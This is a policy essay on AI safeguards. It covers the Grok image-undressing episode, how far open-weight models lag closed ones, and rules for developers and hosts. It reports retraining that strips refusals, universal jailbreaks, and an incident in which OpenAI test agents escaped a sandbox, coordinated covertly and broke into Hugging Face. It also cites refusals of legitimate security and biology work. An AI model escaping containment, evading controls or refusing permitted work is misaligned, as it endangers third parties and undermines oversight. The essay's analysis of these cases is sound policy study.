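X, the social network owned by Elon Musk, provided the closest thing to a natural experiment on what happens when a popular AI product lacks a safeguard. Tools that make clothed people in photographs appear undressed had existed for years, and some already reached millions of people, but they were usually separate apps or websites that people had to find and pay for. In late December 2025, X introduced a free feature that let users ask Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs other people had posted. Grok published the results on X.

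Requests to sexualize pictures of women soared after December 31, when Musk shared a Grok-generated image of himself in a bikini, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Some of the pictures were of children. Grok's permissiveness was partly deliberate, since xAI had added a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content the previous August. Indicator's *Grok’s mass undressing event isn’t an aberration. It’s the new normal* cites a CNN report that, at a meeting shortly before the episode, Musk had complained about restrictions on Grok's images and videos.

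Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analyzed the images that Grok's account posted over 24 hours on January 5 and 6. She counted about 6,700 an hour that were sexually suggestive or appeared to undress someone, according to TechSpot. The other leading sites for such images averaged 79 an hour.

TechSpot describes the 79 as those sites' combined output, which would mean Grok was producing about 85 times as many images as all of them together. If 79 was instead the average per site, five such sites would make about 400 an hour, and Grok would still have produced 17 times as many. Neither ratio is an equal comparison, because Oh's count for Grok includes pictures that were merely suggestive, and because Grok posted its images in public, where a researcher could find them, while specialized tools can deliver theirs privately.

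The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, produced the largest estimate of how many sexualized images Grok generated. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok generated on X between December 29 and January 9. Software classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualized, and 101 as sexualized images that appeared to show children. Applied to all 4.6 million images, those rates give about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

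Sampling error would change the larger number by only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children is proportionally less certain, at roughly 19,000 to 28,000, because it rests on just 101 images. The definition of a sexualized image is a bigger source of doubt, because the center counted any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that the center did not look at what users had asked for, so the total includes invented people as well as altered photographs of real ones.

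The New York Times gave a lower estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women over nine days. That is about 8,300 an hour, compared with 11,400 in the center's estimate, which also covers men and children. Both are of the same order as Oh's 6,700 an hour. Indicator gives 6,700 as Oh's total for the whole day, but that would be fewer than 300 an hour, which can't be reconciled with the other two estimates.

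None of the three shows how many people appeared in these pictures against their will. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, conservatively estimated that about one nonconsensual sexualized image a minute appeared in the stream it watched on December 31, early in the episode. Some of the later images came from adult performers who asked Grok to alter their own photographs to attract attention. The number of victims could still be very large even if it is far below 3 million.

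### After the restrictions

X first limited the feature to paying users on January 8 or 9 (reports differ). *The Grok Nudify Controversy* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that subscribers could still use it to digitally undress women. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the following weekend, and the Philippines did so a few days later. Britain's Ofcom and California's attorney general opened investigations, and the European Commission asked X to keep relevant documents until the end of 2026.

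On January 14, X restricted Grok's ability to undress real people in images. X pledged to block such images where they are illegal, according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026), but it was not clear at first which places those were. Grok's separate app reportedly kept producing them. On January 21, the Philippines lifted its ban on Grok after xAI agreed to change the tool there so that it could not make pornographic content.

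These events support premise 1, because governments got a large developer to make changes within two weeks, and the Philippines did so in about one week. But the changes were local, like Google's censored search engine for China. Users in the Philippines lost the tool, while users in countries with no law against the images might have kept it.

Apple and Google could also have applied pressure. Their app stores prohibit such apps and had removed similar ones by other developers but, as Engadget reported, they left Grok's in place. An app store is well placed to enforce a rule against a small follower, but may be reluctant to enforce it against a firm as prominent as X.

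The restrictions' effect on the number of images is unknown. Oh's analysis ended on January 6 and the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample on January 9, so neither covers the period after X limited Grok on January 14. Even a steep fall would have been hard to attribute to the restrictions, since Indicator had already predicted that the craze would fade by itself.

A proper test would also have counted images on the other sites, in case people moved there. Take Oh's figures, with 79 as the other sites' combined output, and suppose that X had removed the feature completely. The effect on the total would then depend on how many of Grok's images people went on to make elsewhere:

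| Share of Grok's images that people make elsewhere | Fall in the total |
|---|---|
| 10% | 89% |
| 50% | 49% |
| 80% | 20% |

The last row assumes that users would behave like Pornhub's visitors, who found other ways to continue about 80% of the viewing they had done on compliant adult sites. A result nearer the first row seems more likely here, because many people on X were joining in a joke that everyone could see, and a paid website that delivers a picture in private doesn't offer that. But the episode may have taught some of them to want such images. In the search experiment, people who had been paid to try Bing often kept using it, and some of Grok's users may similarly have looked for a substitute.

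### What the episode can support

Removing a safeguard led to 3 million images, but it was only one of several things that changed, so we can't infer that requiring a safeguard would prevent the same number. The tool was also free, it was part of an app that people already had open, and a celebrity with an enormous following was promoting it. Grok posted each picture publicly, which gave other users the idea. A free tool without safeguards on an obscure website would presumably have produced far fewer images.

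No rule changed either. The Take It Down Act of 2025 had already made it a crime in the United States to publish such images of real people without their consent. Its requirement that platforms remove them within 48 hours of a complaint did not apply until May 2026. Neither provision required developers to make their models refuse to generate the images. The case is therefore evidence of what a leading firm's product did without a safeguard, but only indirect evidence of what a law would have achieved.

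It also counts images rather than people. Three million images could come from a million users who made three each or from 30,000 who made a hundred each. The first would be the kind of additive harm that defaults prevent well. In the second case, the effect of a default would depend largely on whether those 30,000 people would have gone to another tool.

The developers of the other leading assistants prohibit this use, and Grok was the only mainstream model marketed as sexually permissive, but Wired found that people had used Google's and OpenAI's chatbots for the same purpose. Nobody can repeat Oh's count for those chatbots because they do not post their images in public. Even a low failure rate could produce many such images, since ChatGPT's users were generating 1.5 billion images a week by November 2026, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026). If 0.2% of those got past its safeguards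 and sexualized a real person, that would be 3 million a week. The true rate is not public and may be much lower.

Despite these reservations, the episode is good evidence for the part of the argument about convenience. Dedicated tools had been available for years to anyone who searched for them. Giving X's users one for free greatly increased the number of images they made. A default can influence people who will do something harmful when it takes one sentence but not when they have to find a website and pay, and many of those users were evidently in this group.

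### The people who run their own models

Producers of child abuse imagery, by contrast, prefer open models, according to the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks such material (cited in Casper, 2025, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*). These models run offline on a person's own device, where no company can moderate their output, so safeguards in ChatGPT or Grok have no effect on images made this way.

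This is close to the concentrated harm that makes the formula's result small, but neither Casper nor the foundation's finding, as he quotes it, gives the share of images that come from open models. The Grok episode suggests that the share is below 100%. The foundation also found sexual imagery of children that users had made with Grok's separate app, and the sample from X contained more of it. Apparently, some people will commit even this crime on a company's servers if its product allows it.

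Some committed users did the same while they could. Indicator, citing 404 Media, reports that members of Telegram groups traded advice on using Grok to make sexual deepfakes. One complained that so many people were doing it openly under women's posts that they would ruin it for everyone else. He evidently expected X to act and preferred Grok in the meantime. As with the drug cartel that used WhatsApp, this doesn't show what such people do once the product changes, but those who want to keep making sexual deepfakes have a substitute that no developer can withdraw.

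A safeguard at the leading firms may therefore prevent many sexual images of one kind but few of another, even though the two kinds look alike to a regulator. A teenager who sexualizes a classmate's photograph because the tool offers the option would have to learn about open-weight models to get around the safeguard, while someone who collects abuse imagery probably knows about them already.

### Whether open-weight developers copy safeguards

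People who move to an open-weight model keep some protection if its developer has copied the leaders' safeguards. In 2026, the nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. The model was only a few months behind the leading closed models on cybersecurity and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. It refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

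On this evidence, Z.ai had copied the leaders' abilities and none of their safeguards. However, in later tests cited by the House committees, Z.ai's newest open-weight model at first refused about 95% of requests. The company may have added safeguards, or the two sets of tests may have used different requests. Either way, a developer that does not copy a safeguard at first may do so later.

The testers then trained out most of the refusals, cutting the refusal rate to between 3% and 6% at an estimated cost of $4,400, according to Bot Mutiny. One business charged about the same amount to remove the emission controls from a single truck. But an altered model can be copied, so the cost per user falls to almost nothing.

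In late 2025 Casper counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, that their makers had explicitly altered to remove safeguards. Many are probably versions of the same few originals, and nobody knows how many people use them. These alterations imply that open-weight developers do include some safeguards, since there would be no reason to remove them from a model that never refused anything.

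Developers have found it difficult to make those safeguards hard to remove. According to Casper, most methods applied after the main training withstand only a few dozen to a couple of hundred steps of hostile retraining. A more promising approach is to leave dangerous material, such as details about biological hazards, out of the training data. In one study he worked on, this made a model about ten times as resistant as earlier methods had. A skilled user can switch off a model's refusals, but would have to teach it the missing knowledge, which may still be possible. It is also hard to filter so much data accurately.

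Whether developers that trail the leading firms add a safeguard depends on who wants it. A company that puts a chatbot in front of its customers doesn't want it to produce pornography or instructions for a crime, so a developer has a commercial reason to prevent both. But few customers would notice whether the model refuses to help with a biological weapon. Chinese developers also face government pressure, but Graham Webster, a researcher at Stanford, notes that China's AI rules are aimed at political content and social stability more than at catastrophic misuse in biology or cybersecurity. A developer that follows those rules may restrict its model carefully and still do little about the dangers that worry American officials.

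Some customers want fewer refusals for good reasons. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Defenders have to ask many of the same questions as attackers, so a model that refuses those questions is no use to defenders either. If closed models refuse as often as Claude did in SaferAI's test, security teams as well as criminals will move to open-weight models, and coverage will fall among people who do no harm. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos replied that the benefit to defenders is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot.

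Closed models also have weaknesses. The research group FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are ways of phrasing a request that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of requests. Jailbreaks can also be copied, but when the developer of a closed model learns of one, it can block that jailbreak for all its users, much as Apple blocked the software that reset stolen iPhones.

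Developers of open-weight models have begun to offer safeguards as separate products. Mistral released Shieldstral, a small model that screens text and images against rules written in ordinary language. A business can run it alongside any open-weight model, including one that never refuses a request, but the business's customers are protected only if it installs Shieldstral.

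## Binding closed AI developers when open models follow within months

The Chinese developer Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on November 4, 2026. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level on a broad index of AI ability 64 days earlier. If a law requires safeguards only in closed models, people who want Fable 5.1's abilities without those safeguards may have to wait only about two months.

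### How long the lag is

By December 3, Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed, because the gap widens by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the research group Epoch AI found a longer lag in cybersecurity, of six to seven months. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores behind this October estimate in *The Epoch Brief*. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between two closed OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Some of the index's scores are based on only a few tests.

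Timing explains part of the difference between Raschka and Epoch. Epoch counted back from October, but Z.ai had released GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August. At release, the model was only about four to six months behind. Epoch also could not include Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was not yet available.

The measured lag also depends on which ability researchers test. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, on simulated computer networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. Kimi performed about as well as a closed Anthropic model from June, according to the institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It was therefore about five months behind at hacking when its weights came out, but only two months behind overall. Raschka counted only closed models that the public could use, so his method can miss an ability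 that a developer has but hasn't released.

Open-weight models don't always trail further in cybersecurity than in other areas, however. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model's overall abilities were similar to those of a closed model from December 2025, but its cyber abilities matched one from February 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, reports a lag of four months on short hacking tasks and almost seven on a long simulated attack.

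| Open-weight model | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General, on its release date | 64 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General, on December 3 | 93 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Long simulated cyberattacks | about 5 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity, in October | 6 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | General | about 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |

Developers can also concentrate on a particular skill. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws. On CyberGym, a public test of that skill, GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5, which was then about two months old. However, public tests may generally overstate the abilities of open-weight models. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, compared results on 17 tests and found that open models lagged by four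 to six months on those with public data but by eight to ten months on private ones.

The lag between open and closed models shows no clear trend. The British institute measured a lag of six to ten months in cyber ability through most of 2025, and that gap has since narrowed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag in general ability at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months in the length of task that models can complete. By its figures, that length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, the best open models would catch up in about 11 months, but small changes in either rate would change that estimate considerably.

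### How a law can change the lag

A rule that slows closed developers could shorten the lag between closed and open models. If a law had delayed every closed release by ten weeks, no closed model available to the public would have matched Kimi K3.1 Pro when its weights came out. Customers who wanted the best model would have had a reason to leave the regulated firms. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that in June the Trump administration was still debating how to release two of Anthropic's leading models when GLM-5.2 appeared.

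But delaying the leaders may delay the followers too, because some followers train their models on answers from the leaders' models, a method called distillation. In July, the White House science adviser said that Moonshot had built an earlier model, Kimi K3, by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale (Stout 2026, *Open Models, Closed Minds*). Anthropic has said that three Chinese developers collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

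If open-weight developers owe much of their progress to distilling closed models, a law could lengthen their lag by making closed developers check their customers more carefully. Such a law would affect open-weight models without applying to their makers. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many months it would add to the lag.

### Labels, children and everyday abuse

The lag matters little for many duties that a law can place on an AI product. California's SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026, applies to companion chatbots. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must say that it is an AI and, by default, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. The operator must also take steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors.

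A teenager who doesn't mind the reminder has no reason to look for a chatbot without one, even if an open-weight model is as good as the leading firms' models. The law also binds whoever operates the chatbot, regardless of which model it runs, so an operator that switches from a closed model to an open-weight one to save money still has the same duties. A law that applied only to the developers of closed models would stop covering a chatbot whenever its operator made that switch.

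The argument about defaults is strongest here, because premises 1 and 2 hold for most users and much of the harm comes from what a product does to people who never asked for it. The argument applies nearly as well to rules against everyday abuse, such as undressing a classmate in a photograph, since the Grok episode suggests that many people will do this only when it is easy. The rule is weakest for teenagers who want sexual conversation or images. They may look for a foreign app that ignores Californian law, much as visitors to Pornhub found other sites.

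Labels on AI-generated pictures are a less certain case. Most people who make a picture for a birthday card will leave the label on, but labels matter most on fake photographs meant to deceive, and the people who make those have a reason to remove the label or use a model that doesn't add one. A labeling rule can therefore miss much of the deception even if nearly all pictures keep their labels. It is more useful against accidental confusion, as when someone shares a joke picture and strangers take it for news.

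### Biological and cyber misuse

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including rare but severe misuse such as getting help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

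The Act also applies to open-weight models. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the voluntary code that helps developers comply with the Act advises all of them to build in safety measures before release. Because developers of open-weight models can't easily monitor misuse after release, the code recommends that they concentrate on safeguards beforehand and on warning the companies that use their models. But others can remove those safeguards, and a European fine doesn't delete the copies that people have already downloaded.

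A safeguard in the leading closed models works as a default against severe misuse only for people who lack the skill or persistence to find another model. That group may be shrinking. The British institute tested GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that their safeguards were barely an obstacle. DeepSeek's model refused some hacking tasks but usually complied after the testers asked a few more times. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers working with Anthropic, reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never succeeded against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but its result is consistent with the British one.

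Open-weight models also make attacks cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, the British institute paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and would have paid $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developer's list price. An attacker who waits five months for an open-weight model may therefore be able to attack many more targets for the same money.

### What a few months can buy

A rule on closed developers mostly delays skilled attackers. How much harm it prevents depends on what defenders do in the meantime. Suppose attackers could do steady damage with a new ability for 12 months before defenders fixed the flaws it exposed. If defenders get the ability five months before attackers do and use the time well, the attackers have seven months left, and the damage falls by 5/12, or about 42%. If the repairs take five months or less, the head start could prevent nearly all of the damage.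 If defenders never finish the repairs, the head start only delays the damage by five months.

The calculation assumes that defenders have access to the new model during those months. Anthropic arranged this voluntarily in April 2026, when it gave only trusted organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Fasano et al. write that these organizations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model, and that GLM-5.3 ended this head start about five months later. A law that kept a dangerous model from everyone, including defenders, would have achieved far less.

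Defenders who find thousands of flaws also have to fix them and get the fixes to users. Epoch reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Firefox's makers had published the fixes but not yet shipped them to users. Until users have the new version, a published fix can show attackers where the flaw is.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, has questioned how much this time was worth. About a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, he argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview's weights in April, because he had seen little public evidence of serious harm from GLM-5.3. A rush of critical vulnerabilities that people called "Black October" followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he largely stood by his argument but said he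 was nervous about it and that "fine" might be the wrong word.

The events of September do not show what would have happened in April, because defenders had spent the months in between using Mythos Preview to look for flaws. If GLM-5.3 did little damage, the danger may always have been modest, or the preparation may have worked. Lambert also does not show that open-weight models caused the attacks reported in October. His comparison is useful mainly because it gives a concrete prediction to check as more people use the model.

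The benefit of extra time is less clear for biological weapons. A company can fix a known software flaw in days, but the vaccines, stockpiles and better ventilation that protect a population from a new disease take years. By the reasoning above, a five-month delay prevents a smaller share of the harm when defenses take longer to build, although even a small share could matter a great deal if the possible harm is enormous.

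### The break-in at Hugging Face

A model can cause harm that a law might address before anyone outside the company has used it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, it ran the tests in a sandbox meant to be cut off from the internet and disabled certain safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Running as agents, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program inside OpenAI's systems, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. A research model used only inside OpenAI did much of this, together with GPT-5.6 Sol.

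Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In May, for example, agents used Artifactory to communicate with one another in ways OpenAI had not expected. In early July, agents compromised the program and caused an outage.

Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16. It had gone to the police before it knew whose models were responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. The breach was serious, but its immediate consequences were limited. Booth points out that the same behavior in a hospital or a power grid could have had much worse consequences.

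Coverage and retention are irrelevant to this incident because no customer received the research model. OpenAI says the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the agents' activity as unsafe. The company could therefore have complied with a rule about what users receive and still had the accident. Open-weight models didn't cause the accident, and their existence would not have weakened a law requiring better security during testing.

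California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, is a law of this kind. It requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report certain safety incidents to the state. As the legislature passed it, a developer must report losing control of a model if someone dies or is injured as a result. It must also report a model that deceives it to evade controls in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke that behavior. It is unclear whether either requirement covers the break-in, which hurt nobody and began in a test of hacking skill. A duty on a developer's conduct can work regardless of what most users receive by default, but only if its definitions cover the accidents that happen.

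Binding closed developers also depends on someone being able to check them. OpenAI let two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research work on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorized message board. METR has since called for fuller independent investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, these would establish which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had encouraged the behavior, and whether the developer's planned fixes address the causes. A full inquiry could take weeks or months and would require deep access. OpenAI gave access voluntarily this time, but a law could require it.

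The break-in is a problem for premise 5, that setting the default matters more than a law's other effects. It shows that a closed developer can cause harm through its own carelessness, which a rule on the few firms with the most capable models can address without any help from users. One incident with limited consequences can't prove that these other effects matter more than the default. Still, supporters of such a law would do better to claim that defaults are its main benefit against everyday abuse, and to defend testing and security duties separately.

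Duties on conduct are limited too, because they may not bind open-weight developers. If these developers are four to seven months behind in hacking ability, they will soon be testing similar agents, perhaps in a country with no such law. The lag gives them time to learn from OpenAI's mistakes if investigators publish what went wrong, but they may choose not to.

### Whether to prepare or restrict

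Writers on open-weight models draw different conclusions from the short lag. In *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the London law firm Mishcon de Reya argues that limits on access are temporary and that lasting protection has to come from better defense. The firm compares the problem to encryption, where engineers assume that an attacker knows the method and design a system that is secure anyway. It says closed weights "may buy time", but capable attackers will eventually get similar tools.

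This amounts to rejecting premise 4 for cyberattacks, and the measured lag supports the firm there. Its conclusion doesn't extend to everyday abuse, where the people a rule stops are not determined attackers. The firm's two claims are also more compatible than its emphasis suggests. Better defenses take time to build, so a rule that provides time is more useful to a country investing in them.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander argues that a lag of about six months would also help with the danger that an AI system might turn against people. If closed developers learn to make their models safe but open-weight models remain dangerous, he argues, the closed models will have six months to warn people and help them prepare. He is neutral about open weights and opposes spending political effort on restricting them now. For ordinary misuse, he expects governments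 to do little until a first, fairly small disaster and then to act decisively.

Alexander's plan relies on open models continuing to lag behind closed ones, which they roughly have, and on a small disaster coming first. He acknowledges the strongest objection to the second assumption, which is that biological attacks are so rare that AI might go from doubling their effect to multiplying it a thousandfold without anyone attempting one in between. A ban passed after a disaster also can't recall the model used to cause it. The ban could still stop newer and more dangerous models, so a late ban is better than none, but anyone who had kept a copy of the old model could still use it to cause similar harm.

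### Whether rules favor the leading firms

Kristian Stout argues that bans on open-weight models would mainly benefit a few American companies by protecting them from cheap competition. He doubts that export controls can contain files that anyone can copy almost for free. He thinks defenders need open models because a subscription costing $200 a month can't protect billions of devices. He argues that governments should concentrate on the firms that provide access to models, since these firms can see how customers use the models and can often prevent abuse at the lowest cost.

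The objection about incumbents is strong against a ban on open weights but much weaker against a law that binds only the leading closed developers. Such a law gives open-weight rivals an advantage, because they can leave out a costly safeguard. It might still favor the leaders over smaller closed developers if it applied to both and only the leaders could afford the lawyers. Stout's proposal is close to premise 1, since it would use the firms between a model and its users to change what those users receive.

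Anthropic wants the same safety tests for open and closed models. According to Mishcon de Reya, the company does not propose to ban open weights and regards models without dangerous abilities as a public good. It would require testing of every sufficiently capable model but exempt smaller developers. It also supports tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China and a crackdown on large-scale distillation. Critics see self-interest in these proposals, since a rich company can afford testing more easily than a small open-source team. Mishcon de Reya considers the exemption a genuine attempt to answer the critics, but thinks AI companies should not set the threshold alone.

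Testing open and closed models equally would raise coverage and remove the advantage that a leaders-only rule gives to open-weight developers. The White House's current voluntary reviews examine certain closed models for cyber risk but do not cover open ones, according to The Next Web. The weak point of Anthropic's proposal is that the strongest open-weight developers are Chinese, and an American testing law can't make Z.ai submit a model before posting it online. The law could bind Amazon, whose best open-weight model is about six months behind the leaders, but that would give American businesses another reason to choose the Chinese model Kimi.

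### Releasing models in stages

Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open a model only as far as they can show is safe, rather than choose between fully open and fully closed. Most models could stay fully open. Developers would offer the most dangerous ones only to researchers with verified credentials, or let people use them in a controlled setting without downloading the weights. Medical databases already work this way. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any level of openness.

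Z.ai did something similar when it gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3 and held back the weights for two weeks while it worked on safety. The delay was much shorter than the five months that Mythos Preview gave defenders, and afterward anyone could download the model. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, have a lasting requirement that organizations register to use the models best at exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

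Staged release is a sound idea for careful developers, but it does not bind the others. Özcan and colleagues give an example. In May 2025, Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction. That same month, DeepSeek updated its open-weight R1, which scored higher on general tests. Those tests did not measure the danger that worried Anthropic, so the two models may not have been equally risky. But if they were, Anthropic's caution protected people only from misuse of Opus 4. A single developer that publishes everything can undo the restraint of all the others whose models are about as capable.

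Another proposal avoids the question of openness. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating the largest AI developers as companies, rather than writing rules for each model or use. A developer that spends enormous sums on AI research would have to manage its risks properly, whatever it was building that year. This approach suits the Hugging Face case, where the most important model was not a product. The proposal doesn't depend on the premises about users, but it would be a poor way to protect children from a chatbot that a small company has built on someone else's model.

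### When safeguards drive people away

Heavy restrictions on closed models can also reduce their own coverage by pushing users to open models. Mishcon de Reya says that commercial models regularly refuse security testers' requests, even when a client has authorized the work in writing. It says that running an open-weight model locally is the only reliable way to do some of this work. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 during the July attack is another example. Alexander says that Claude Fable at one time shut down when he asked it an ordinary biology question.

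A stricter safeguard can prevent less harm than a moderate one if it drives more people away. Suppose a moderate safeguard stops 80% of the harmful requests that reach it, and 90% of the people who might make such requests stay with the product. It then stops 72% of the total. If a stricter safeguard stops 95% but annoys so many people that only 70% stay, it stops about 67%. If the people who leave are all security professionals, the stricter safeguard prevents more harm, but defenders have worse tools or use models that nobody monitors.

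The usual reply is to apply different safeguards to different users. A hospital's security team could register, prove its identity and get a model that answers its questions, while anonymous users face the stricter safeguard. OpenAI and Anthropic already do this for organizations, and Mishcon de Reya also favors tiered access with real accountability. But registration doesn't help an independent researcher who has no employer to vouch for her, or a company under attack that can't wait a week for approval. It also doesn't help people who prefer an open-weight model because it is cheaper or because their data must stay on their own computers.

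### Rules for hosting services

A developer loses control of an open-weight model when it publishes the weights, but most people who use a large one still do so through a company. Even heavily compressed, to half a byte each, GLM-5.3's 320 billion parameters take up 160 gigabytes, several times the memory of a good home graphics card. It is much easier to pay a hosting service to run the model.

A law could treat a hosting service much like a closed developer, requiring it to screen requests, close the accounts of people who misuse a model, and check the identity of customers who want help with hacking. The British institute points out that these measures require control over access to a model. The developer of an open model gives up that control, but a host still controls its own customers' access.

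A rule on companies that host open-weight models would restore a default for people who use one without knowing or caring that it is open-weight. It would also make severe misuse somewhat harder. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer match the leading models within a year. If that still holds, a person with only a home computer would have to wait up to a year for a dangerous ability instead of four to seven months. Someone with more money could rent computers from a cloud company and install the model there, so the rule would delay that person much less unless it also covered cloud companies.

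Hosting rules would miss companies such as Airbnb that run their own copies of the models, although a law like SB 243 can regulate what such a company's product does. The rules would also raise the problem that Pornhub faced, because many hosts offer the same models and a customer who dislikes one host's filter loses almost nothing by moving to another, possibly abroad. A filter that customers hardly notice, such as one that blocks sexual images of children, could stay in place across most of the market. But a filter that often refused legitimate security work would drive customers to hosts without it.
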